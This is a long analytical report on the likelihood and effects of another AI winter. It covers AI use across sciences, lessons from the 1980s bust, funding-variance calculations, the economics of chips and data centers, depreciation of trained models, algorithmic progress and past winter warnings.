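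Principal component analysis is one established tool. A botanist measures the length and width of several hundred leaves. Each measurement has a variance of 4, and because long leaves tend to be wide, the two have a covariance of 3. The method replaces them with two new numbers, one for overall size and one for shape. Size has a variance of 4 + 3 = 7, and shape has a variance of 4 − 3 = 1. Size therefore accounts for seven-eighths of the variation, and the botanist can often ignore shape. The reduction is much greater with dozens of measurements. The calculation runs on any laptop with free software, so it would still work if AI companies went out of business.

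Older methods like this one account for much of the adoption in these studies. The most common AI methods Hao and colleagues found include support vector machines, which sort data into categories by drawing a boundary between them, and image-recognition networks from the 2010s. Language models joined the list only recently.

Trišović's study itself depends on a rented model. Trišović gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sentences that cited a language model, with some surrounding text, and it labeled each citation as background or actual use. Its false alarm rate was 6% when checked against hand-labeled sentences. If OpenAI withdrew the model, nobody could repeat the analysis exactly. A newer model might label the sentences differently, so it would need its own check.

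Researchers don't have to rent general-purpose models, however. Castro-Torres and colleagues did a similar job with Qwen-2.5-7B, which anyone can download. They ran it on a public supercomputer in Barcelona, where the job took 96 chips about 92 hours. As long as they keep a copy of the model, they can run it again, whatever happens to the company that made it.

Researchers also move to newer language models faster than they used to. Trišović estimates that scientific use of models released in 2019 peaked about four years after release, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after 18 months. The 2023 figure is uncertain because the data stop at the end of 2025, so a model from that year has at most three yearly data points. If the trend is real, researchers who build a study around one model will have to replace it increasingly often.

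### Chatbots as writing aids

In a survey that Trišović cites, 81% of researchers said they used language models. Much of this use is help with writing, coding or finding papers, which is probably the easiest use to give up. Most of it would not count as adoption in the studies above.

Estimates of AI-assisted writing rely on statistical traces in the text. According to figures Jedlička reports, it may have affected as much as 22% of computer science papers and about 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar detection to the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) finds such signs in the majority of publications in medicine and biology.

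These methods can detect that a chatbot was used on a text, but not how much the researcher relied on it. Asking a chatbot to check grammar may leave similar traces to having it write the whole introduction. Authors also adapt their wording. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", a word chatbots overused, was rare in papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

Apart from word choice, researchers found few changes in papers that coincided with the arrival of chatbots. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022 and 199 less frequent. Papers had already been gaining sections, tables and technical terms for years, and mostly continued to do so at the same pace. One exception was the number of references, which began rising faster in the health and life sciences, possibly because chatbots make it easier to search the literature.

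## Would AI's spread across research fields cushion a collapse?

Roughly as in the last winter, AI's spread would probably protect the methods that other fields already use and some of the people who know how to use them, but it would do much less for research on AI itself. Few biologists or physicists have a reason to pay for that research.

AI's spread across research fields might cushion a collapse because many scientists who use AI get their funding from outside the AI industry. A biologist who uses a neural network to count cells in microscope images gets money from a health agency or a university, and a physicist who uses one to sort particle collisions gets it from a science agency or a national laboratory. These funders want results in biology and physics, and don't need AI companies to become profitable. If venture funds lost faith in AI, the biologist would still need to count cells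 and could still use the network to do it.

AI work in other fields couldn't prevent a collapse in spending, because this report's definition of a winter counts private investment and capital expenditure, not research grants. It could affect the other condition, a fall in research posts, conference attendance or publications. If that work held up well enough, a halving of investment would count as a financial bust, not a winter. But a fall in any one of the three indicators meets the condition, so other fields would have to keep hiring as well as publishing.

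### From expert systems to the genome

*A View from the Dark Side* (Searls, 2007) gives a first-hand account of how the cushion worked last time. Searls had spent ten years in biology laboratories before joining the computer maker Burroughs in 1985 to do AI research. Burroughs then merged with Sperry, which had focused on selling AI products, and Searls went from studying how to represent knowledge in software to tracking sales of Lisp machines. The company's research money shrank as its mainframe business declined and AI went out of fashion.

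By then Searls had been building a biomedical group at the company for several years. As the company's money ran out, he and a colleague, Chris Overton, won several grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 1991 the two moved to the University of Pennsylvania to help build a genome center. The growing effort to read the human genome needed people who could write software to put DNA fragments in order, regardless of what investors thought of expert systems.

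This fits the argument for a cushion, but the new field was small at first. In 1993 Searls helped organize the first meeting on Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology, and a little over a hundred people came. Attendance at the main American AI conference that year was almost 4,000 below its 1986 peak. Many of the missing attendees were vendors, but even so, bioinformatics (the use of computing to study biological data) can't have absorbed more than a small fraction of the researchers who left. By 2007 the biology meeting drew up to 2,000 people, about twice as many as the AI conference, but that was about twenty years after the winter began, too late to help most people who had lost an AI job in 1988.

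Searls also had two advantages that other AI researchers lacked: a background in biology, and a very large public project that needed programmers just as companies stopped hiring them. Someone who had spent the 1980s writing rules for bank loans had nowhere comparable to go. Even Searls found NIH grants hard to win in the early 1990s and spent a great deal of time raising money.

During the boom, companies had moved in the opposite direction. IntelliGenetics, one of the first serious bioinformatics companies, had renamed itself IntelliCorp and sold tools for building expert systems. In the 1990s investors funded a new wave of bioinformatics startups, most of which failed, while the bioinformatics groups inside drug companies lasted. Searls thinks those groups survived because they could start using new kinds of data as biology changed, whereas a startup had to keep supporting the product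 it had sold. If that is right, AI will survive best where it is one tool among several in an organization with another purpose.

AI's spread across fields also provided little cushion because DARPA paid for most American AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The NIH, the National Science Foundation and NASA funded AI for health care, scientific research and space exploration. They could keep doing so after DARPA's cuts, but it wasn't their job to replace the money that general AI research had lost.

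### Methods that stopped being called AI

Once an AI method works reliably, people tend to stop calling it AI. This is known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved.

Expert-system techniques stayed in use in the 1990s, sometimes under other names. According to Communications of the ACM, programmers kept writing if-then rules but called them "business logic", and also used them to protect computer networks. Senator describes how Oracle and other database companies made rule processing a feature of their products. *AI By Any Other Name*, an article from the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, reports that NASA's CLIPS, a tool for building expert systems, entered the public domain and found many users in industry, government and universities. It also reports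 that AI vendors turned to practical products, such as software that detects credit-card fraud, and avoided the AI label.

Researchers renamed their work too, partly to get grants and partly because some considered it a different subject. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, lists informatics, cognitive systems and computational intelligence among the new names.

Some of the most important work had never been called AI. In the 1970s IBM began research on speech recognition because it wanted a new market for its mainframes. Its group gave up on encoding the rules of language and instead calculated which words tend to follow which. The texts it used included 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. IBM did not regard this work as AI, according to Communications of the ACM. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced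 handwritten rules in mainstream research on language.

Neural networks had dropped out of AI textbooks by the 1980s, but psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers continued to work on them. David Rumelhart, a co-author of the 1986 paper that showed how to train networks with several layers, was a psychologist. Researchers in other fields therefore kept the method behind the present boom alive. However, the method depended on them mainly because many AI researchers had given up on it around 1970, long before the investors of the 1980s arrived.

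So the techniques survived well, but the field that produced many of them benefited little at the time. A bank that bought fraud-detection software paid a software company, and an AI laboratory could hardly cite the sale in a grant application if nobody called the product AI. Researchers who had dropped the AI label were also slow to return to it. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, tried to recruit machine-learning specialists for its program committee and found few interested. Their own main conference, on neural information processing, had begun in 1987 and grew much larger than the main American AI conference.

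The winter may even have improved the field's ideas. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI became more varied once researchers lost faith in the approaches that had dominated it. They worked on insect-like robots, programs that "evolve" by recombining the best of many attempts, and networks of probabilities that update as evidence comes in. When conference attendance recovered in the early 2010s, it was spread over about a dozen meetings instead of two. This variety may have helped AI's long-run progress, but it did little for graduate students who needed grants in 1990.

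### Hendler's warning

James Hendler, a computer scientist who had managed a DARPA program, worried that spreading AI money across other fields could help cause a winter. Hendler (2008) asked in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, an editorial in IEEE Intelligent Systems, whether AI was headed for another one and answered, "Not if we take action now." According to *AI winter*, he saw American and European funders steering AI money toward applications and joint work with traditional sciences, such as bioinformatics. He expected this to lead to a winter in the 2010s.

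On this reasoning, research is a pipeline in which basic research produces new methods, applied research makes them useful, and companies turn them into products. Suppose the whole process takes eight years, and funders move half of the basic research money into applications. Nothing bad happens at first. The number of applied papers rises, because there is more money to write them and a stock of recent methods to apply. Applied researchers begin to run out of new methods only after several years. A funder who judged AI's health by how many biologists use it would see growth throughout that period and might conclude that the policy was working.

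Hendler used the 1980s as an example, arguing that expert systems did not have to be brittle. The government had cut basic research in the 1970s, so when companies needed better methods at the end of the 1980s, researchers had none to offer. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, adds that Hendler expected such cuts to take five to ten years to have an effect, because projects already approved would continue to completion. Hendler also blamed AI researchers, who had "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry in favor of topics where they had made less progress. The third cause he gave was a sudden drop in the price of the hardware needed to run AI programs, which upset established positions in research.

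Hendler's forecast turned out badly, since the present boom began four years after his 2008 editorial. His warning was conditional, so the lack of a winter doesn't strictly refute it. But even if funders had changed course in 2008, that could hardly have produced a boom by 2012, especially one that came from methods Geoffrey Hinton and others had been developing since the 1980s.

Applied work on neural networks often led to new general methods, which also fits the pipeline poorly. Bell Labs developed its networks on handwritten ZIP codes, with training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate mail sorting. Later, according to Communications of the ACM, researchers applying neural networks to translation invented the attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of a text. Today's language models depend on it. Money for applications can therefore pay for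 basic advances, at least when researchers are free to change the method. A biologist who runs a finished program on new data is unlikely to make such an advance.

Some evidence also supports Hendler. Senator recalls that during the winter, funders tended to favor specific applications, such as image understanding and planning, over more general approaches to AI. Neural networks then remained marginal until the 2010s. More money for basic research might have helped them succeed sooner, although they also needed much faster computers and far more data than anyone had in 1990.

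Companies don't easily fill this gap. *Funding Research*, a blog post on research policy, explains that much research yields only a better way of thinking about a problem, which a company has trouble profiting from. Researchers have repeatedly asked governments to fund such work. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) called for separate programs for basic and application-driven research. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) recommends that public agencies support what industry neglects, including methods that don't rely on ever larger models. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), scientists ask for flexible funding to explore new AI techniques and say it matters as much as funding for established applications. All of these requests come from people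 who might receive the grants, though the requests may still be justified.

Hendler's argument is stronger now in one respect. AI companies have recently funded a lot of general research because each needs a better model than its competitors, and industry now produces nearly all notable models. If investors left, much of that research would stop at once rather than after five to ten years. Biology grants would still pay people to use AI models, but no biology grant could cover the billions it takes to develop a new model family.

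### When more fields make funding steadier

Spreading AI funding across research fields reduces risk if the fields don't all fail together. A standard formula for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies around its average, gives a sense of how much it helps.

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each field's share of all AI research funding. Assume that the yearly percentage change in every field's AI funding has the same variance, V, and that any two fields have the same correlation, r. At r = 0 the fields move independently, and at r = 1 they rise and fall in lockstep. Then:

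- concentration: H = w₁² + w₂² + …
- variance of total funding: V × (H + r(1 − H))

The H inside the brackets comes from each field's own swings, and the rest comes from pairs of fields moving together. Because the shares add up to 1, their squares and the products of all pairs also add up to 1. The squares sum to H, which leaves 1 − H for the pairs.

With ten equal fields, each share is 0.1 and H is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the correlation between fields is 0.2, the total has 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 times the variance of a single field. If the correlation is 0.8, the total has 0.82 times the variance, so spreading across fields reduces the variance only slightly.

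| Correlation between fields | Ten equal fields | A hundred equal fields | One field with 60%, ten with 4% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The square root of the variance is easier to interpret because it is roughly the size of a typical swing. If one field's AI funding typically swings by 30% a year, the total for ten such fields of equal size swings by about 16% when the correlation between fields is 0.2 and by about 27% when it is 0.8.

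Adding more fields can't reduce the variance below r times that of a single field, where r is the correlation between fields. At a correlation of 0.8, going from ten fields to a hundred makes almost no difference. AI's spread to fields with different sources of money therefore matters more than the number of fields it reaches.

The last column looks more like actual AI research, where computer science accounts for far more of the work than any other field. Even with a low correlation, half of the variance remains, because the other fields are too small to offset a bad year in the biggest one. The 60% figure is only an illustration.

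The formula treats good and bad surprises alike, but a winter is an extreme bad one. It also assumes that r stays constant. Correlations between investments often rise in a crisis, and correlations between research budgets could too, so using a value measured in calm years might greatly understate the risk.

### What could hit many fields at once

Government science budgets are probably the most dangerous common factor. If a crash in AI shares caused a recession, tax revenue would fall, and a government might then cut biology and physics in the same year, although neither field caused the crash. Interdisciplinary AI work at universities would be especially exposed. *AI winter* points out that money flows through established departments, which tend to protect their core subjects when budgets shrink. A biology department might cut its machine-learning post before its genetics post. Searls ran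 into a milder form of this problem in good times, when university committees could not decide whether bioinformatics belonged in biology or in computer science.

Science budgets may also be growing less independent of AI investors. *SoK* (2025), a paper on research that combines computer science and law, describes some 80 years of generous US government support for research as "now winding down" and suggests the AI industry as a possible replacement. This would help researchers while the boom lasted, but they would then depend on AI investors, and the argument for a cushion would no longer apply to them.

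Fields that otherwise have little in common may also depend on the same rented models. If a company withdraws a model or raises its price, the linguists and chemists who use it are all affected at once.

Computing prices could weaken or strengthen the cushion. A chip shortage would raise costs for every field that runs large models. But if the shortage ended because AI companies stopped buying, universities could get computing time cheaply, and their AI work might grow while the industry shrank. Something like this happened around 1987, when ordinary workstations and desktop computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines but let many more people run expert systems. Cheap hardware after a bust would make AI work in fields that use AI without selling it less likely to decline along with the industry.

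A label's bad reputation can spread too. *AI winter* quotes a 2006 newspaper report that the word "robotics" hurt some companies' chances of getting money, and a 2007 remark that "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had failed. Both came nearly twenty years after the bust. Researchers outside AI can avoid the label fairly easily, though. An ecologist who identifies birds from recordings can describe the project as a bird survey and mention the neural network only in the methods section. Anyone who counts papers by searching for "AI" would then wrongly conclude that such work had stopped.

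Nobody can estimate r reliably from this, but it depends on what causes the collapse. If investors decided that AI companies were overpriced, most science budgets would be unaffected at first and the correlation would be low. In a deep recession with public spending cuts, the correlation could be close to the 0.8 in the table.

### If rented models cost ten times as much

If investors stopped covering AI companies' losses and the companies raised the price of their models tenfold, the effect on a research group would depend on which kind of AI it uses.

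Much of the AI used in other fields consists of established statistical tools. Researchers who rely on them, like the botanist with the leaf measurements, would hardly notice a collapse.

Groups with specialist models would be fairly safe in the short run. A weather center that runs its own forecasting model pays for chips and electricity, not for tokens. Biologists could keep using the protein structures that AlphaFold has already predicted. But improvements could stop. Google DeepMind's parent company, under pressure from shareholders, might decide not to pay for a successor to AlphaFold. Public laboratories could take over some of this work, because a specialist model costs far less to train than a frontier model, but they may lack the staff and computing time.

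The price rise would hurt researchers who rent general-purpose models. A sociologist might want to sort 100,000 abstracts by topic, with the model reading 400 tokens and writing 50 for each. At Claude Fable 5.2's current prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the job costs $520, of which $320 is for reading and $200 for writing. After the tenfold increase it would cost $5,200, which is unpleasant but affordable for a group with a grant. Sorting all 227 million works in the largest study of AI adoption would go from about $1.2 million to $12 million. Many groups would have to switch to a small downloadable model, as that study did, and check its accuracy by hand before trusting its labels.

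Agents that carry out whole projects would be the hardest to keep. If a group runs 20 analyses a month at $150 each, it spends $36,000 a year. At ten times the price it would spend $360,000, enough to hire several people to do the analyses instead. Groups that had already replaced their analysts with agents would be worst off, with neither the staff nor an affordable agent. Chatbots that polish prose would be easier to do without, because researchers could switch to a cheaper model or write the text themselves.

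Rising prices would therefore hit many fields at once, but mostly through the newest and least essential uses of AI. The fields that had handed the most work to rented agents would suffer most. Most others could carry on with downloaded models, though perhaps nobody would pay to train better ones.

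## What else would survive a fall in private investment?

Today's chips and trained models would mostly stay in use, and AI would probably keep improving, though more slowly. Governments could save much of the research, but they spend far too little on AI to replace what companies spend on data centers.

### Would governments fill the gap?

Government agencies could start the earlier downturns because they paid for so much of the research. Companies now build nearly all the notable models, so governments have less power to cause or prevent a winter.

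The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of what companies spent on AI in 1985. A program of the same relative size would cost about $74 billion a year, based on the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. If the four companies halved their spending, governments would have to spend about $370 billion a year to make up the difference.

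State money plays a larger part in China. China received only 3.6% of the private AI investment that Stanford HAI recorded for 2025, or about $12 billion. According to Beating's study on Huxiu, the Chinese data firm IT Juzi counted 150.4 billion yuan that year (about $21 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar) and 307.7 billion yuan (about $44 billion) in the first half of 2026. Beating attributes the gap to state funds, local industry funds and money that companies raise after listing on a stock exchange, most of which Stanford HAI leaves out.

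Chinese state funds might keep paying after private investors panic, because officials also want to avoid depending on American technology. But companies that raise money on the stock market need high share prices, and a funding total that doubles in half the time looks more like a boom than a stable source of money. Even at the pace of early 2026, Chinese AI funding from all these sources would equal only about 12% of the four American companies' capital expenditure.

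Europe's public supercomputers can keep some model-building going, but on a small scale. A French consortium used one of them, Jean Zay, to train Lucie 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion.

Saving research jobs would be much cheaper than replacing data centers. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including some computing time, $5 billion would pay for 10,000 of them for a year, and that is less than 1% of the four companies' planned capital expenditure. Saving those jobs could determine whether a bust counts as a winter under the definition used here.

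Government support is harder to predict. Governments spent on AI in the 1980s because they feared foreign rivals, and that fear is at least as strong now. Defense agencies also have a better reason to continue than DARPA had in 1987, because many of the systems work. But a crash would put further pressure on US science budgets, and political opposition to new data centers would make it hard to defend bailing out their owners. Grants for researchers seem more likely than a rescue of the industry.

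A slump that began in American markets might also leave much of the field intact in other countries. According to Carnegie Endowment figures that Beating cites, the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%.

### Chips and data centers

Fenollosa (2025) argues in *The end of the winters* that a crash today would bring only an "AI autumn". It would leave behind working models and cheaper hardware, much as the American railroad bubble left track, whereas earlier busts left researchers with mostly useless programs.

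Chips, however, age much faster than railroad track. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that racks of chips make up most of the cost of a modern data center. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) assumes that the chips in the Jean Zay supercomputer will last ten years, six of them in intensive use, compared with 20 years for its cooling system and 25 for its power supply. So the longer-lasting parts, which are most like track, make up the smaller share of the investment.

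Still, ten years is longer than many AI winters. Companies often retire chips sooner because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. To test what discarded chips can do, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026, *DumpsterCluster*) bought 128 used Nvidia V100s, a model from 2018, and ran them for a year in a cluster built entirely from second-hand parts. With software written for the purpose, the cluster could run a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

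A V100 cost $10,000 at launch and $60 by March 2026. The whole cluster of 128 chips would have cost about $22,000 by then, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. But at 300 watts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chips would use about $34,000 of electricity a year, more than the price of the cluster. Old chips therefore make most sense where electricity is cheap. A winter would probably extend their useful life, since fewer new chips would make them obsolete.

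Data centers can also keep running after the companies that built them fail. Suppose one costs $100 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and brings in $120 million a year in rent. The owner recovers the investment in one year, which is about what *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates at current rental prices, with a wide margin of error. If rents fall by three-quarters, the owner has $10 million a year left after running costs, and recovering the investment would take ten years. An owner with large debts would probably go bankrupt. But the data center still earns more than it costs to run, so someone could buy it from the lenders for $20 million and recover that in two years. It would shut down only if rents fell below the running costs.

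The makers of Lisp machines left much less behind. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993, and its assets sold for about $535,000 two years later, according to Beating. Few people wanted a computer designed for one language that had fallen out of favor. Today's AI chips can run almost any neural network, so they should still sell as long as people use neural networks.

Halving the amount of money spent on chips would not halve the number in use, either. Suppose companies add 10, 20, 40 and then 80 units of computing power in successive years, and every chip runs for four years. Then a bust cuts purchases to 40 units a year:

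| Year | Added | Retired | In use at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of the boom | 80 | 0 | 150 |
| First year of the bust | 40 | 10 | 180 |
| Second year | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Third year | 40 | 40 | 200 |

If purchases stayed at half their peak for three years, as in the definition of a winter, computing power would still rise by a third. It would rise more if chips improved or ran longer. This assumes that the chips keep running after their owners fail and that somebody can afford to rent them. The failure of one laboratory would not leave most chips idle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

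### Trained models

Using a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes in use, and about six for each token in training. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing as running it on 45 trillion. If a question and its answer total 1,000 tokens, that is enough for 45 billion exchanges.

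However, the cost of running models grows with their use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models from many companies, handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026. If investors stopped subsidizing use, customers would have to cover the running costs, although nobody would have to pay to train the existing models again.

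Zhang and colleagues used OpenRouter's data to measure how quickly a model loses commercial value. Its parameters never wear out, but the median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took roughly four-fifths of the lost share. (The marketplace was growing so fast that a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before.)

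In their model, the speed of the loss depends on two things:

rate of decline = customers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability

At the measured rate, a model loses about 7% of its remaining market share each week. In a market of constant size, it would earn about 14 weeks' worth of its starting revenue over its lifetime (1/0.07 ≈ 14). If rivals improved half as fast and the rate of loss halved, it would earn 29 weeks' worth and still have about 16% of its starting share after a year, instead of 3%.

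A winter that slowed progress would keep existing models commercially useful for longer. The benefit would vary with the task. In programming, a frontier model's share on OpenRouter halves in nine weeks, while in translation it doesn't decline at all. A company that has built a model into its own systems would probably keep it longer than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch unusually easily.

Access to a closed model depends on its owner, or on whoever buys it in bankruptcy, as with Character.AI's models. Downloadable models are more likely to survive because thousands of people already have copies. Keeping one running would take little money, as the cluster of $60 chips shows.

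### How much does progress depend on computing power?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models since 2023. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic takes the rare step of publishing its loss curves, revealing three very strong internal models"). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

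backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the number covers all of a model's training, including reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. A reply adds that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

A run of that size is fairly cheap by the industry's standards. An Nvidia H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour, so 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Yet the Claude 5.5 family reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. Four runs of that size, one for each model in the family, would account for less than 6% of the total. Experiments, failed runs, data and staff presumably account for most of the rest.

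Kaplan's figures also show capabilities rising without better pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 predicted text equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, but it also uses computing power, so the scores are only weak evidence that progress is cheap. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

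Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. In their equation, a model's score on a test depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep it is for that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took the same tests, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if those two have no tests in common.

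They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is the gain from more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, a capability that costs $140 million to reach today would cost about $24 million in a year and $4 million in two.

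The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of models. One family implies a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The central figures imply that better algorithms alone would raise capability by 0.3 units a year, a little over half the 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. This share roughly agrees with Kaplan.

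An older result suggests that algorithms can improve on much smaller budgets. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match the 2012 image-recognition breakthrough fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. But small laboratories may benefit less from newer improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

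### Computing power for finding better algorithms

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two leading downloadable models and reports that the computing power used to develop the more demanding ones doubled every year. However, Barnett doubts that limits on computing power alone would slow such research much.

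The effect of a cut in investment depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that it largely can under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all under another that accounts for the growing size of frontier-model experiments. The data don't yet show which set is right.

AI now does some of the thinking in AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also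 have bought more computing for research as its researchers became more productive, and that counting this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Applied to a funding collapse, it gives:

| Labor, compared with before | Computing for research, compared with before | Pace of progress |
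|---|---|---|
| Same | Half | 73% |
| Half | Half | 50% |
| Double, thanks to AI | Half | 107% |
| Double, thanks to AI | A tenth | 52% |

Labor here includes work done by AI, which needs chips too, so a laboratory might not be able to double its labor while cutting its computing. The formula also assumes that labor can partly replace experiments. If it can't, the third row would be close to 50%.

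These are immediate effects, and the slowdown could get worse over time as good ideas become harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if computing grows half as fast, the doubling time becomes 14 months. Under OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending on computing, AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For tasks it completes 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The dates are probably out of date after the acceleration of 2026, but the delays give a sense of how much computing could matter.

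Ho and colleagues expect considerable progress even if the computing used to train a model stops growing, but they assume researchers can keep running more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues slow the growth of both, which explains the apparent contradiction. If neither grew, progress in their model would eventually stop. They also assume that computing is the only limit on finding better algorithms, which makes their forecast close to a worst case for a slowdown of that size. The forecast doesn't cover an outright fall in computing power, but slower growth is more likely in the first few years after a crash because existing chips would stay in use.

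### A collapse without a stall, and a stall without a collapse

AI could keep improving even if funding collapsed. Laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. A laboratory that lost its investors could release such a model without paying to train another. Cheaper chips and better algorithms might then sustain progress for several years, although some of the best-funded research would end.

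Better algorithms could even contribute to a fall in spending. If a company can train an equally good model for a sixth of the money, it might buy fewer chips. So far companies have used such savings to build better models, but they would have less reason to do so if customers were satisfied with existing models.

Conversely, if all the laboratories stopped improving their models, each model would hold its market share for longer, and its maker could save the billions it spends developing a successor. Some laboratories might finally make steady profits, but these might not last, because competitors with equally good models would cut their prices and downloadable models would catch up. Customers would still have useful AI at a low price, but investors who had paid for rapid progress would probably sell their shares. Companies would also have little reason to keep spending so much on research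 or new data centers.

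## How probable is another AI winter?

The chance that another AI winter begins before the end of 2031 is probably about 10%, though anything from 4% to 22% is defensible. The historical rate of AI winters gives a starting estimate of 7% to 23%, depending on which winters and years one counts. Every public warning since 2008 has been wrong or premature, but this is weaker evidence against a winter than it seems. Prediction markets mostly cover whether an AI bubble will burst, which is much more likely than a winter.

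### Warnings from 2008 to 2019

In 2008 Hendler warned that a winter was coming unless funders changed course, and gave no probability. The present boom began four years later.

More warnings came in 2018, when self-driving cars were falling behind schedule. VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) reprinted a blog post by Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, that had drawn nearly 250,000 views by that autumn. Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to happen at some point, though nobody can predict when. He thought the winter might come "sooner rather than later".

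Some of Piekniewski's evidence was weak. The AI researcher Andrew Ng tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016 and 0.26 times a day in 2018, which Piekniewski took as a sign of fading confidence. The technical argument was better. Image-recognition programs had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times as much computing power as the 2012 breakthrough, so Piekniewski concluded that just making neural networks bigger no longer improved results. That conclusion didn't hold for language. According to Kahn (2025), in *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?*, OpenAI discovered in 2019 that a network trained on large amounts of text could also translate and summarize.

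Total corporate investment in AI rose from $79.62 billion in 2018 to $360.73 billion in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. These figures understate the money going into AI because they exclude publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure (Our World in Data, *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type*, 2026).

Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars would miss their deadlines, but wrong to expect the rest of AI to suffer for it. Others made the same mistake. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) warned that the public promises of Tesla, GM and Ford could have serious consequences for the whole field.

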